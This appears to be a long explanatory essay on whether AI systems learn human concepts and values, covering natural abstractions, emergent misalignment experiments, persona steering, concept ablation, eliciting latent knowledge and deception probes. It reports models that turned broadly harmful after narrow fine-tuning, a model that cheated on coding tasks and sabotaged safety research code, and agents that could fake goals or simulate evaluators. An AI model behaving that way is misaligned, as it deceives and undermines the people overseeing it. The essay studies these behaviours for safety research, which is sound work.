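Another commenter argued that an AI would need these concepts anyway, because human behaviour depends on them. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, people often try and fail to say what they would value if they thought harder, and a good predictor of what they say might represent the values they are trying to describe. The commenter saw no reason for the AI's own goals to resemble those values. Wentworth later took a similar view, writing that an AI may well have the concept "easy for a human to understand" but will use it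 as a fact about humans, not as a guide to its own thinking.

Reflective concepts are therefore less of an obstacle to an AI understanding human values than to its sharing them. However, the argument about prediction assumes that there is an endpoint. Another commenter doubted this, because what people pursue differs from what they say they value, and both may be unclear in circumstances far from any that people have experienced.

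### The predictor that thinks in quantum fields

In a thought experiment from the same debate, an AI has an entirely alien ontology. It models the world directly as quantum fields and has the enormous computing power this requires. Its developers train it to match the judgements of a wise philosopher. While she is in the room, the AI can predict the physical events that make up her answers, so it gets every judgement right. Its score doesn't show whether it is tracking what she values or only those physical events.

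The developers then use the system for decisions that she never sees. If it had been modelling her beliefs, it could go on doing so. But it may have been tracking the sound waves in one part of the room, or the state of the memory chips that held her writings. It could still track these after she has left and the chips hold something else, but they would no longer have anything to do with ethics. If the system goes on optimising for them, the results could be almost anything.

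Some participants asked why the ontology should matter if the system can predict exactly what a person would say. Developers could tell it to run a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation, and it could work out what people mean by "company" and "accept". Wentworth answered that the system's goal is expressed in its own ontology. The system may be able to answer questions in human terms without pursuing anything those terms describe.

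A critic with a machine-learning background raised a more practical objection. Developers routinely test models on data held back from training and adjust them until they do well. If a model did worse on material written after its training, the company would lose money and so have a strong reason to fix the problem. Training on separate documents also does little to teach a model where a particular file is stored. The critic thought the problem in the example came from the system's near-omniscience rather than from alien concepts, since a system with ordinary human concepts could also end up tracking the wrong physical record.

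The example's defender accepted that no real system could do the calculation and offered it as a worst case. A system with limited resources has to compress, so it is much more likely to model the philosopher's beliefs than the air around her. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, so the example mostly shows what would be lost if the hypothesis were false.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on the system modelling the world in quantum fields. Even a system with entirely human concepts could learn to pursue "what the reviewer will approve" instead of "what is good". The two goals give the same answers wherever the reviewer judges well, and tests on held-out data won't distinguish them if the same reviewers label those data. The critic suggested that someone could always be present to check, but it is hard to see how people could check every output of a product with millions of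 users.

### Too many candidates

Most people who doubt the second premise doubt that any natural abstraction corresponds to human values. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, worried instead that too many might. People describe one another in several ontologies, and more than one of these contains a concept called "human values". In *Take 4*, he argued that if any of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and that they may form a continuum.

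Suppose a model has separate concepts of what people choose, what they say they value, and what they would endorse after reflection. All three include clean water, but they differ on cigarettes, which some people buy while saying they wish they didn't. If a developer wants the model to use the third concept, training it only on examples like clean water won't distinguish that concept from the other two. The more candidate concepts there are, and the more similar they are, the more carefully she has to choose her examples. In Steiner's view, the structure of the world then determines most of what the developer would otherwise have to specify, but the hopeful argument needed it to determine nearly all of it.

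He added a related worry a day later. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, training does little to make it learn a second, so its random starting point may determine which of several adequate concepts it learns. He expected networks to converge on something as basic as "discrete object", but "human values" is far more specific.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learners favour it and the easier it is to point to in their models. AI systems should mostly use the most natural candidates. For values, the post suggests that the most natural candidate would be a minimal latent, a small model of what the various versions of good human values have in common. A commenter objected that this seems to concede the point, since the AI would learn something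 other than the values people want it to pursue. The author answered that pursuing the minimal version would be "existentially safe", but gave no argument for this.

The reply is right that naturalness comes in degrees, but the proposed target is doubtful. In the example above, the common part includes clean water but not cigarettes. A powerful system that pursued only the common part would have no reason to protect anything on which the versions differ, and it might sacrifice those things for a little more of what the versions have in common.

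Developers could also aim for something less ambitious than human values. A commenter on Steiner's post thought an AI would be enough if it could complete one technical task, understand what counts as a strange side effect, and then shut down safely. Another participant in the debate guessed that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than human values are, though perhaps only in environments full of human minds. Concepts like these have fewer rival versions, so Steiner's objection is weaker against them.

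### From having a concept to pursuing it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts, not goals. Two chess players can describe the board with the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, while each tries to beat the other. Sharing these concepts even helps them work against each other, because a player who understands what her opponent is protecting knows what to attack. Similarly, an AI might learn that people dislike a certain behaviour and conclude only that it should hide the behaviour.

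The hopeful argument therefore needs a reason why training would connect the two. Wentworth argues that a system with access to a simple representation of human values can easily score well in later training by using it directly. Byrnes compared this to meeting a stranger who shares no language with you and points to one power outlet and then another. The stranger almost certainly means power outlets rather than places where you shouldn't put a screwdriver. Likewise, a few labelled examples of good outcomes might be enough to pick out a concept of human values that the model already has.

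But the data-collection process that produces the labels is never a perfect measure of what people value. A model that learned to predict that process would score better than one that relied on values. Wentworth hoped the data would be noisy enough to hide the difference.

Suppose, for example, that reviewers follow their real values in 98% of cases and in the other 2% approve of answers that merely sound confident, and that a random tenth of the labels are wrong. In a set of 100 labels, the two explanations ("good" and "approved by reviewers") differ on only about two, which is too few to tell them apart. In a set of 100,000, they differ on about 2,000, and about 1,800 of those labels will fit "approved by reviewers", so the random errors no longer hide the consistent bias.

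Wentworth admitted that the right amount of noise may not exist. He thought most training objectives are so poor that even a little data would show the difference, and he hoped developers would find better ones by trying many and keeping the systems that behaved well. The main danger he saw in this was deception, since keeping the systems that look good to people selects for looking good, even if no system plans to deceive.

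It's unclear whether natural abstractions make deception more or less likely. If the intended goal is a natural concept, training is more likely to produce that goal than a crude substitute. But a system that understands the goal well could also use that understanding to fake having it. Researchers have argued for both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Yudkowsky raised this step as a separate concern in his reply to Wentworth. He doubted that machine learning could reliably point an AI at the right concept, even if the AI's ontology contained it, and he guessed that more of their disagreement lay here. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed. He doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either, and places his hopes in methods such as redirecting an AI's internal planning. So even Wentworth, who proposed the argument, gives its third premise little support.

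Byrnes also thought that shared concepts would leave the main difficulty unsolved. Developers would still have to choose the right concept, connect the system's motivation to it, notice when it stops making sense in unfamiliar situations, and test all this somewhere safe. He thought 10% was much too high for the default path. If things did turn out well, he expected it to be because people had solved these problems by trial and error, so he wanted them to start now.

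Soares reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023 and was more sympathetic to its aim than to its results. Like Wentworth, he used the example of a gas, where even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent, to predict a particle's speed after a long time. He had independently arrived at the same hope that "tree" and "window" are a little like this, and that a theory could help people recognise such concepts in an AI or shape which ones it learns.

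He did not think the mathematics of the time brought this closer. The theorem he examined held only for infinitely many variables, and he pointed out that there are only finitely many windows. Natural latents have since removed that problem, but his other objection still applies. Even if a theorem identifies the redundant information in a system, he could not see how it would lead back to recognising concepts in an alien mind.

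Soares also disputed Wentworth's claim that a market can turn down certain gains because each member has a veto. For example, Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob refuses the reverse. Soares pointed out that if both are capable reasoners, they can agree in advance to accept both deals, which leaves each $2 better off. Wentworth appeared to change his mind. The example makes groups look more like single agents with one set of values, but only where people can bargain in a common currency, and they often can't when they disagree about values.

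### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have given more direct evidence about whether models have a simple concept of good or bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they gave it a short further round of training on new examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes recommended that AI enslave humanity, and it gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. A version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

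The control experiments are more informative than the rates. In one, the user said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The answers contained the same kind of flawed code, but the model did not become broadly harmful. Flawed code made the model broadly harmful only when it implied something about the intentions behind the answer. In another, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

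Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more reliably by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. The effect occurred in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A change that could add only one direction to a single layer's activations was enough to cause it.

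Soligo and colleagues then found a direction in a misaligned model's activations by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and acceptable answers. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misbehaviour in versions of the model they had fine-tuned on different data. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters.

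Turner and Soligo's group also tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. They succeeded only when they added a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became generally bad, because this fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network. The result is close to what the hopeful argument predicts about concepts, since training on a few thousand examples of one kind of misconduct used a general concept that the model already had.

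In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from training that was closer to its normal practice. A model that had read descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tasks learned to use them during training, and other misconduct increased at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. This suggests that the effect depended on what the cheating meant in context, as it did with the security class.

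These experiments are good evidence that language models have a compact concept of bad conduct, and that training can link behaviour to it. They are much weaker evidence for a compact concept of human values. The OpenAI feature suggests that the concept of bad conduct is something like "the way a villain talks", which models could have learned from fiction and online arguments. Avoiding villainy would settle few of the questions that decent people disagree about, and a single direction that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones can't distinguish between Steiner's many versions of "good". All the models learned from human text, so the results don't show that a different kind of learner would form the same concept.

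Most answers in Betley's main experiment were still acceptable, so the model had not simply exchanged one goal for another. Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning weakened the good behaviour that earlier training had added. It would be useful to fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of good conduct, such as returning lost property, and test whether it becomes more honest or more careful in unrelated situations. If it improved as broadly as the other models deteriorated, the case for a compact concept of good conduct would be much stronger.

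### Whether the attachment would last

The experiments cast doubt on the fourth premise. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o at length to be helpful and harmless, but training on 6,000 examples of bad code undid part of that. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with only a few hundred harmless examples. Such easy repair is somewhat reassuring while a developer controls the training, but it also suggests that a system's disposition to behave well can change whenever it learns from new data.

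The concept itself can change too. As an AI learns more, it may replace its old ontology with a better one, as physicists did when they gave up the idea of heat as a fluid. Anything a goal referred to in the old ontology then needs a counterpart in the new one. This is a version of the pointers problem in which both models belong to the same AI. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would guarantee a counterpart if the old concept was a natural latent and the theorem's other assumptions held, but nobody has shown that any concept of human values meets these conditions.

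Wentworth did not expect alignment by default to be reliable enough to survive repeated increases in scale. In the long term, he hoped to align one system of roughly human ability and use it to find better methods for its successors. He thought the default path had an advantage for this plan over two more elaborate proposals: inferring a utility function from human behaviour, and training an AI to imitate a person who can consult a huge hierarchy of assistants. Both aim at an approximation of what people want, and each generation of AI might make the error worse. For example, a system that only tries to look helpful would design a successor that was better at looking helpful. A system that really pursued human values would not pass on such an error, though it could still make ordinary mistakes. But people would have to trust it to design its successors with no sure way to tell which kind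 of system they had.

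## What the findings could change in training

Wentworth gives the default path a low chance of success, but developers can try to improve those odds by choosing which examples they train on or by acting directly on a model's concepts. How well either method works depends on which concepts the model already has.

### How much data it takes to specify a goal

Suppose a developer wants to pick out the concept "tree" from a million separate concepts that a model already has. Choosing among a million equally likely options takes log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, and it provides a full bit only if the answer would be "yes" under half of the remaining candidates, so the developer needs at least 20 labels. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, each provides at most 0.53 bits, and the developer needs at least 38.

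Nobody knows how many concepts a model has, but the exact number has little effect on the minimum number of labels. With a billion concepts, that minimum would rise only from 20 to 30.

A well-chosen example can give more information than a yes-or-no label, which helps explain how babies learn words so quickly. If a parent points at an apple and a thousand of a million possible concepts apply to it, the example rules out the rest and so gives about 10 bits of information. "Red" and "round" are still candidates, so a green apple would be a better second example than another red one.

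Specifying a goal takes more data if the model lacks the concept and the developer has to build it from others. Picking out three existing concepts takes about 60 bits, and the developer needs more to specify how they combine and to rule out unintended cases. In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken, which fit the definition. Specifying a goal also takes more data if concepts form a continuum. Fixing the proportions of a mixture of two concepts to one part in a thousand takes another 10 bits, and the result will still be slightly off. These figures are calculated from the definition of a bit, not measured on real models.

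### Examples that separate the candidates

Examples on which the candidate concepts agree don't help a developer distinguish between them, however many the developer collects. Suppose the candidates are "what people approve of" and "what is good for them". Clean water fits both. The two differ when a patient asks about a lump and hopes to hear that it is nothing. Reassurance may win her approval, but an examination would be better for her.

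If the two concepts conflict on one request in 50, a thousand random requests will include about 20 that help tell them apart. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, each label on one of those requests changes the odds between the concepts by a factor of nine. Three labels that support the same concept make it 729 times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely at the start. A developer who looks for requests where the concepts conflict can therefore learn as much from a handful of labels as from hundreds on random requests.

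The labels have to be right in the cases where the concepts conflict, which are also the hardest to label. If the patient rates the answers herself, her labels will favour reassurance and point to the wrong concept. The developer could ask a doctor, or ask the patient again a year later. This is slow and expensive, but the developer needs it only for these few examples. What people say they want is also a poor label for what they really want. Wentworth complained on AXRP that people tell him their favourite food is kale salad, and he suspects they are describing what they would like others to think.

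The hopeful argument in *Alignment By Default* relied on data too noisy to reveal how the labels differ from people's values. Collecting cases where the two conflict instead makes the difference as clear as possible, but the developer has to know the rival concepts to find those cases. If the model's concepts resemble human ones, she can guess many of the rivals from ordinary language. Otherwise, the model may have a concept that nobody has thought of and that fits every training example. Such convergence would therefore help her choose examples as well as reduce the number she needs, though nobody appears to have tested this inference.

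Something close to this selection already works in practice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to stop fine-tuning on narrow bad data from making a model broadly harmful. One way is to mix in ordinary helpful conversations. They scored each candidate conversation by

*s* = (*L*_misaligned − *L*_aligned) / (*L*_aligned + *ε*)

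where *L* is the average loss of a misaligned or an aligned model on the words of the answer, meaning how badly the model predicts them, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the score. If a reply that sends a patient to a doctor has a loss of 2 under the aligned model and 3 under the misaligned ones, it scores about 0.5. A recipe with losses of 2 and 2.1 scores about 0.05, because both kinds of model would write it.

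Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on those made the model's other answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. The remaining conversations gave the best overall results of any method they tried, while randomly chosen conversations had only a mediocre effect. Computing the score requires examples of misaligned models, so it can't separate the intended concept from a rival concept that no known model has learned.

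### Retargeting the search

A developer who could read a model's list of concepts would not need labels to pick one. Retargeting the search is a proposal to set an AI's goal in this way. Wentworth describes three steps in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended goal.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept.

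Satellite navigation works a little like this. The same planner can find a route to any address, so a driver can change the destination without making the planner worse.

The inner alignment problem is that a system may acquire a different goal from the one its developers train for. Wentworth argues that retargeting would eliminate this problem because developers would set the system's goal directly, though they would still have to choose a good one. He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

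The first step assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is at least roughly true and that interpretability tools are good enough to find the concept. Current models partly meet this assumption. Some of their features reappear in nearly every autoencoder, and they use a concept like "France" for several different tasks. There is much less evidence for concepts that could serve as a goal. Wentworth expects developers would usually have to write the goal in terms of the AI's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and he guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". *The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if an AI has concepts for what people care about, those concepts may be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of a tree is good enough for describing a park, but a system that searches hard for ways to have more trees might settle on things that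 barely count as trees.

The second step assumes that the AI has a general search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth's main example is a man whose job over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting moderation rules for a website. He didn't need retraining for each task. Wentworth also argues that a capable system benefits from using the same search on subproblems. The developer would change only the goal of the outermost search, and the system could still set its own subgoals.

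A commenter doubted that capable systems work this way, because trying out plans takes a lot of computation. A model might come up with ten plans and choose the best, but most of its skill would then lie in the habits that produced those ten. Changing how it makes the final choice would not change those habits. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts help it predict who will win. They would be nearly useless if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. A retargeted AI might then lose out to AIs whose shortcuts suited their goals.

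Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide between any two points. Stockfish and the maze program are both real cases of search, so we can't tell from examples alone which of them a future AI will resemble.

Users can already redirect a language model's behaviour easily by giving it a new goal in the prompt, but this doesn't show that a separate part of the model holds the goal, which the second step requires.

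The third step assumes that an edit has the effect the developer intended in every context. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a certain direction while it was playing an evil character, the evil score of its answers rose from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1. When the model was acting as its usual assistant, the same push left the score at 1.02. The direction strengthened whichever character was active rather than representing evil or any other fixed content. A developer who tested an edit only on the assistant could therefore badly misjudge its effect.

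Partial success in interpretability also would not help with retargeting, though it could help in debate, where AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge. There, a debater could gain from pointing out a single suspicious activation in its opponent. Current models partly meet the first assumption, and whether they meet the other two is largely unknown, so retargeting is still only a proposal.

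### Adding a concept during fine-tuning

Developers can already act on a model's concepts in cruder ways. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up). Extracting one requires only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

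To find a vector for evil, researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once told to be evil and once told to be helpful. The vector *e* is the average activation on the first set of answers minus the average on the second, the same kind of calculation Soligo and colleagues use. Researchers can then suppress the trait by subtracting *e* from the activations while the model answers a user.

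Preventative steering does the opposite during fine-tuning. At one layer, researchers replace each activation *h* with

*h* + *α* · *e*

where *α* sets the strength, and they stop adding the vector once training is over. Making a model more evil in order to prevent evil seems backwards. But the added vector already pushes the model towards the behaviour in the bad examples, so training has less reason to build that behaviour into the weights.

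Kaczér and colleagues found that pushing a model towards evil during ordinary fine-tuning was excellent at preventing broad misalignment, and the model's answers stayed coherent. But it also reduced how well models learned the narrow behaviour in the data. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, it could prevent the model from learning the task at all. One likely reason is that a model pushed towards evil rarely produces the good answers that would earn a reward. Models trained with a penalty on any change in their predictions did badly on an artificial arithmetic task that required them to depart from their usual behaviour.

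Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether models also kept refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised hallucination to at least 89% in every model.

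| Model | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks at strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Scores on the knowledge test moved by at most about two percentage points within any series of runs, so this test would have missed these changes. Much of the change may have been the undoing of damage from the training data, since models trained on sycophancy data were much safer to begin with (8% of attacks, meaning prompts designed to get harmful help from the model, succeeded against Llama, compared with 61%).

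The side effect was welcome in this case, but the sycophancy vector's side effects were mixed. Successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. The larger Qwen model behaved slightly more safely on one test, but on another its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise, but the changes in the table are too large and consistent to dismiss.

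A vector may also represent a slightly different concept from the one the developer intended. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy raised its rate of warranted disagreement with users from 16% to only 20%. Steering with a direction fitted to examples of constructive disagreement raised the rate to 39%, though unwarranted disagreement also rose, from 1% to 5%. Avoiding flattery and giving useful criticism overlap in many conversations, so a developer who wants the second has to provide examples where the two differ.

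### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes an unwanted concept while the model trains. If *u* is the concept's direction, with length one, each activation *h* becomes

*h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model can no longer use that direction, so training has to fit the examples in some other way.

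In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested a similar method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations came from who the model took the speaker to be. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code lay in much the same small region of the activation space, with an overlap of 0.513 compared with less than 0.001 for random regions. This is what one would expect if the model had a single concept of a reckless speaker for all four subjects.

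Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the shared region throughout fine-tuning, that share fell to 0.0%. When a random region of the same dimension was deleted instead, the share was 27.5%.

The deletion also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf's measure of this learning fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of this drop was inevitable, because the same judge scored both kinds of answer, and anything that improves all answers makes bad advice rarer. But giving reckless advice on one subject may also depend on the general concept of a reckless speaker. If it does, no method could delete the concept and keep the narrow behaviour. This would be a problem for some developers, such as one who wanted a model that could write convincing villains.

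Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf deleted the region from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and all of them failed. After one of these edits, Nadaf extracted the concept again and found about 97% of it back in the region the edit had cleared. The study has one author and covers one model, but it suggests that developers should intervene while a disposition is forming rather than afterwards.

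Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Adding, deleting and subtracting the direction therefore have different effects, apparently because the weights adjust to counter a constant push. Subtracting the direction pushes the model away from evil, so the weights adjust towards it, and adding the direction does the reverse. Deleting the direction exerts no such push, so the weights have nothing to counter.

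Removing one direction may leave much of a concept behind. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how clearly 29 models separated examples of 17 concepts from other text. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing random directions did almost nothing. That average excludes cases where removal had no effect or made the separation clearer, so the average across all cases is lower.

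Developers can also limit which concepts fine-tuning may change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) did this for CLIP, a family of networks that match pictures with captions, by restricting changes to a set of interpretable features. The resulting networks performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image than networks fine-tuned with most other methods. But a simpler method, which penalised any change to the representations, worked almost as well, so the main benefit was that researchers could see and control what changed.

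### What natural concepts would add

If the concepts these methods use were shown to be natural, the methods should become more reliable in several ways. The reasons below are untested inferences from the theory.

A natural concept has a counterpart in any other model that meets the theorem's conditions, so a developer could study the side effects of an edit in one model and have some reason to expect similar effects in another. At present, each new model needs its own vector and tests. Natural concepts should also be discrete, so deleting one should do less damage to related concepts. If hallucination and refusal are separate concepts, the side effects that Tang and colleagues found come from a vector that mixes the two, and a better vector would avoid them. If there is no sharp boundary between them, no vector will separate them cleanly.

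In one respect, naturalness would make a concept harder to delete. A natural latent can be inferred from many parts of the input, so a network that loses the concept at one layer can infer it again at the next. Developers would then have to delete it at several layers throughout training, as Nadaf did.

Developers can use these findings before anyone settles the natural abstraction hypothesis. They can extract the same concept with different prompts and from several autoencoders trained with different seeds, then edit only the directions that the results share, because a direction that appears in a single run is more likely to be a product of the tool. If training rewards a model for a good reading of its internal representations, the model may learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour, which would make the reading uninformative.

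### Training towards human judgements

If systems don't converge on human concepts by default, developers can train them towards those concepts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for image networks in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They started from a public collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out.

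A network answers the same question through the similarity *S* of its representations. The chance that it treats pictures *a* and *b* as the closest pair among *a*, *b* and *c* is

exp(*S_ab*) / (exp(*S_ab*) + exp(*S_ac*) + exp(*S_bc*))

If the similarity is 2 between an oak and a pine, 1 between the oak and a bus, and 0 between the pine and the bus, then the bus has a 67% chance of being the odd one out, the pine 24% and the oak 9%.

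The researchers first fitted a linear transformation, plus a constant, to one large network's representations so that its choices and uncertainty matched people's. This "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, out of a possible maximum of about 66.7% because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the teacher to label 10 million sets of three images, drawn from a million ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned other networks to match those labels. This let them use a limited amount of human data to produce a much larger training set.

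They tested the networks on new human judgements at three levels. Guessing would score 33%.

| Judgement | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories, such as animals and plants | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the score compares the networks' answers with the majority answer. The largest gains were in broad categories, where one network had started barely above chance. It had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or backgrounds, and after training it placed them near other animals. This fits the finding that networks agree better on close neighbours than on the overall arrangement.

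The networks also became better at other tasks. They improved at learning a category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on photographs that tend to fool classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human categories are therefore useful to a network for more than imitating people. But these tests also use human categories to define correct answers, so the gains are only weak evidence that a learner with other aims would benefit.

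The success of the simple transformation suggests that much of the human arrangement was already present in the teacher network in another form. If so, this kind of training mostly rearranges information the network already has, and it may work less well where the relevant information is missing. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that this training makes networks more similar to one another, so researchers who use similarity between models as evidence for natural abstractions should leave out models trained this way.

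Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgements vary between people and cultures and contain many mistakes. A network that copies the human ontology also copies these mistakes, which is one half of the pointers problem. *AlignSAE* (2025) offers a way to limit this. It trains a sparse autoencoder in the usual way, then ties some of its features to concepts that people have defined in advance and leaves many others free. In one test, it tied features to 91 kinds of relation. This gives people a fixed place to look for each concept they defined, while the free features can still represent the model's other concepts.

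None of this has covered the concepts that matter most for alignment. People can pick the odd one out of three pictures in seconds, and they mostly agree. They would agree far less about which of three policies differs most from the others in how well it serves people. A network trained on their answers could also use the concept without pursuing it as a goal.

In the table, "inference" marks a change that follows from the findings but that nobody has tested directly.

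| Finding | Change in training | Strength of present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of a million existing concepts takes about 20 bits, and examples on which candidates agree supply none | Collect fewer labels, and spend the effort on cases where rival concepts conflict | The arithmetic is certain, but its use for goals is an inference. Selecting data by a similar rule did best in one comparison of defences |
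| Models use some human concepts across several tasks | Write the goal into the AI's planning directly | Weak. Researchers can find some concepts, but a separate search process in current models remains an assumption |
| Adding or deleting a trait's direction during fine-tuning changes how widely bad behaviour spreads | Use these methods when fine-tuning on risky data, and test refusals as well as general ability | Moderate for models of up to 32 billion parameters, with clear costs |
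| Deleting a concept works far better during training than afterwards | Intervene before a disposition forms | Weak to moderate. The effect was large, but in one model |
| Many features differ between runs of the same tool | Edit only what several runs and methods have in common | Inference. The instability itself is well established |
| Image networks arrange broad categories differently from people | Fine-tune on human similarity judgements, or reserve features for human concepts | Good for pictures of objects, absent for values |

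## What the findings could change in evaluation

Developers also rely on a model's concepts when they test it. For example, a developer who suspects a model of misleading users can train a probe on activations from honest and deceptive answers and use it as a lie detector. This works only if the model has a concept of deception and the probe detects that concept rather than something that often accompanies deception, such as an evasive tone.

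### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose an AI monitors a forest with sensors in the soil, and a forester checks its reports by looking at the leaves. A root disease affects the soil weeks before it affects the leaves. Researchers want to read from the AI's activations whether a tree is healthy, so they train a probe on the forester's labels. The AI may represent both "this tree is healthy" and "the forester would call this tree healthy". The two match for every tree she labelled correctly, so researchers can't tell from those labels which one the probe has found. They differ in the first weeks of the disease, when the probe would be most useful.

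Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking, though the AI may observe it directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence.

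*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem mathematically. It represents the environment as a diagram of causes and effects. Developers can observe only some of these, so the reward can depend only on the observable ones. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

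If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, honest answers sometimes lose reward, so every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, honest agents and simulators both earn full reward, and a training method that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either. Correct feedback alone therefore can't guarantee honesty. This doesn't show that simulators are likely, since real training might favour honesty for some other reason, such as simplicity.

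Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out ontology mismatch, where the AI may have no variable that corresponds to the question. Natural latents address part of this problem by giving conditions under which a person's concept must have a counterpart in the AI's model.

The theorem is about training on behaviour, so one response is to look inside the model. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues tried this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The probes often recovered the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's wrong one, which suggests that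 the model represented the truth separately from its output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on networks with a different architecture.

This is encouraging, but Bob's errors followed a rule that the researchers added with brief fine-tuning. A language model learns common human beliefs from all of its training text, and may represent them as clearly as it represents the truth.

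### How well deception probes work

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one instructing a model to be honest and the other to deceive. They reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers but only 1% of ordinary ones.

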